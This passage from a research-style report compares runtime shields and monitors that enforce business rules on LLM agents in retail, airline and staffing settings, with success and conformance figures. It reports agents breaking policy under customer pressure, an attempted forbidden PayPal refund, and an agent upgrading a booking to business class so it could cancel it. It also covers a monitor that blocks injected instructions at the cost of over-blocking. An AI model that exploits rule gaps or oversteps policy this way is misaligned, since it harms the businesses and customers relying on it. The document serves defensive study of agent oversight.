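| Soteria, retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7% | 100% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Soteria, airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 100% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Soteria, airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 64.0% | 100% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
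| Soteria, Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.8% | 100% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Agent-C also prevented violations when simulated customers tried to make the agent break the rules. On 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone followed the rules in only 23.5% of runs and did the intended harm in 29.4%, while with Agent-C it broke no rules.

Soteria's large gain in retail came mostly from guidance. Without Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a person. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 100% with Soteria. For GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, plans alone gave 44% success, and verifying them and building them from reusable parts raised this to 50%. Adding the monitor raised success to 60% and conformance from 80% to 100%.

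The gain depends on how many attempts the planner gets. In a repeat of the airline test with five runs and only three planning attempts, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, a shield without plans, and the intervals overlap.

With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time per task by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds. Soteria's monitor adds almost no time, but writing plans costs money. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32 because the planner runs again after every customer message. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

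None of these tests involved assigning workers or machines to jobs. The closest case is a refund rule in Agent-C's retail test, which allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Each order therefore has its own set of permitted destinations, just as each job has its own set of eligible workers or machines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions but still tried to send one refund to a PayPal account when the customer insisted, and Agent-C blocked it. But a refund doesn't use up a payment method that another order needs, so the test has no equivalent of Ana's dead end.

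### Who wrote the rules

The 100% figures mean that the monitors enforced the rules their developers had written. They don't show that those rules captured the whole policy, because a missing rule can't lower the score.

Kamath and colleagues wrote Agent-C's rules by hand. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rules from the retail policy. These differed from the handwritten ones, often adding extra checks, but both sets gave 100% conformance and 42.1% success with the small model Qwen3-8B.

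For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules and the researchers went through each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. They ended up with 24 rules for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. While auditing the results, they found and corrected rules that were missing or wrongly encoded. The published 100% therefore applies to the corrected rules, and a firm that installs a shield may not find its own mistakes until the shield has allowed a bad action.

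One of the airline tasks shows how a rule can fail to enforce the policy behind it. An agent without a shield upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround the policy doesn't permit. But their published cancellation rule requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class or one of several other conditions, so it would apparently allow the same workaround if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

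MENTOR relies more heavily on language models. One translates the manual into rules, and another writes sample sessions and labels them as compliant or not. A program checks the rules against the labels, and the models revise their work until the two agree or a limit is reached. This check misses the error if both models misread a sentence in the same way. Results also depend on which model writes the rules. In the Operations domain, the Qwen3 agent's chance of succeeding in all three runs was 64% with rules from Claude Opus 5 and 34% with rules from Qwen3.8.

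A mistyped rule might never apply, so a firm may want a program to check whether its rules can block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go both up and down. A program can do it for a narrower rule language that includes spending caps per recipient. A weekly hours limit that only adds hours fits this language, but one that returns hours after a cancellation may not. The firm can still test its shield by submitting bookings that break each rule and checking that the shield refuses them.

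An eligibility rule is much simpler than an airline's cancellation policy, and even the matching test takes perhaps a page of code. It is harder to keep the records correct and work out which qualifications each job needs.

### Records that change after the check

A shield can allow an ineligible assignment even if the record it reads is correct when checked. If it finds Ana's licence valid just before the regulator's suspension reaches the database, the booking may still go through. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that nothing else changes the data during a session, which a busy staffing office can't ensure.

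Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this problem on 16 computing operations, such as restarting a job or granting access to a system. They changed the data between the agent's read and its write. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless. When the program checked the data and then wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. Three guards that test the data as part of the write allowed no unsafe writes in 3,520 scripted cases each, but they differed greatly in how many safe actions they blocked.

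| What the guard tests at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the database changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the facts that the action depends on still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

The first guard would block Ana's booking after any change to the database, and the second would block it after a change to her phone number. The third would block it only if she was no longer eligible or available. The third check took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, so it adds little delay.

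The second guard needs the version number of the record the agent saw. When the guard took that number from the agent's request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote the wrong number and it happened to match the new version. When the software recorded the number itself, no unsafe writes occurred. A scheduling shield should therefore never take Ana's licence status from the agent's message.

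The third guard missed all five additional hazards that depended on facts outside its list of conditions. It also works most easily when the facts it checks are in the record that the write changes. Staff licences are usually in one table and bookings in another, so the database has to lock Ana's staff record until it has saved the booking. A firm can't lock a regulator's register, and a suspension may take days to reach the firm's database.

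Most of the risk may come after the booking. If the agent books Ana on Monday for a visit on Friday and her licence expires on Wednesday, the shield has to compare the expiry date with Friday, not Monday. If the regulator instead suspends her on Thursday, the shield misses it because the agent makes no new call for it to inspect. So the software has to check all future bookings whenever a staff record changes, update the saved plan, and look up the licence again before Ana leaves for the visit.

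### The cost of blocking too much

A shield can keep out every unlicensed worker by refusing every booking, and real shields can block most of an agent's calls. Ray placed a small language model between an agent and its tools to stop the agent from following malicious instructions hidden in the data. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% of runs to 0.4%, but the model blocked 78% of the agent's calls and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A larger judge blocked only 12% of calls and left success at 24.3%, but its effect on attacks was indistinguishable from chance. In the retail test by Kamath and colleagues, DynaGuard raised the conformance of Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 77.1% but cut its success rate from 25.5% to 9.6%.

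A table lookup avoids this trade-off because it involves no guessing, but the trade-off returns if a model has to decide whether a customer's message describes a gas job. A cautious model would label too many jobs as gas work and keep Ana busy with visits that Cho could do.

The matching test can also block too many bookings. If Ben is ill, no complete assignment exists, so a shield that requires every visit to be covered would block all bookings, including Ana for visit 1. It should instead find the largest number of visits that the available people can cover, which is two, and block only bookings that would reduce that number. Ana on visit 2 and Ana on visit 1 both pass this test, so the manager has to rank the visits if the gas visit matters more. The eligibility rule still applies in either case.

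Repairs cause a similar difficulty. If two bookings become invalid overnight because Ana and another worker lose their licences, an agent that fixes one at a time leaves the schedule invalid after the first step. Zhou and colleagues tested a comparable situation on a simulated power grid with several overloaded lines, in 21 runs on three scenarios. The agent never recovered when the shield allowed only actions that cleared every overload at once. It recovered in at most nine runs when the shield allowed any action that kept the total overload from growing by more than a small margin. It recovered in all 21 when the shield allowed any action that overloaded no new line and made no existing overload noticeably worse.

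A shield that checks only the total number of breaches in a roster would let an agent clear two missed rest breaks by sending Cho to the gas visit. Zhou and colleagues' rule would block that change because it creates a new breach, but would still let the agent replace Ana before dealing with the second worker.
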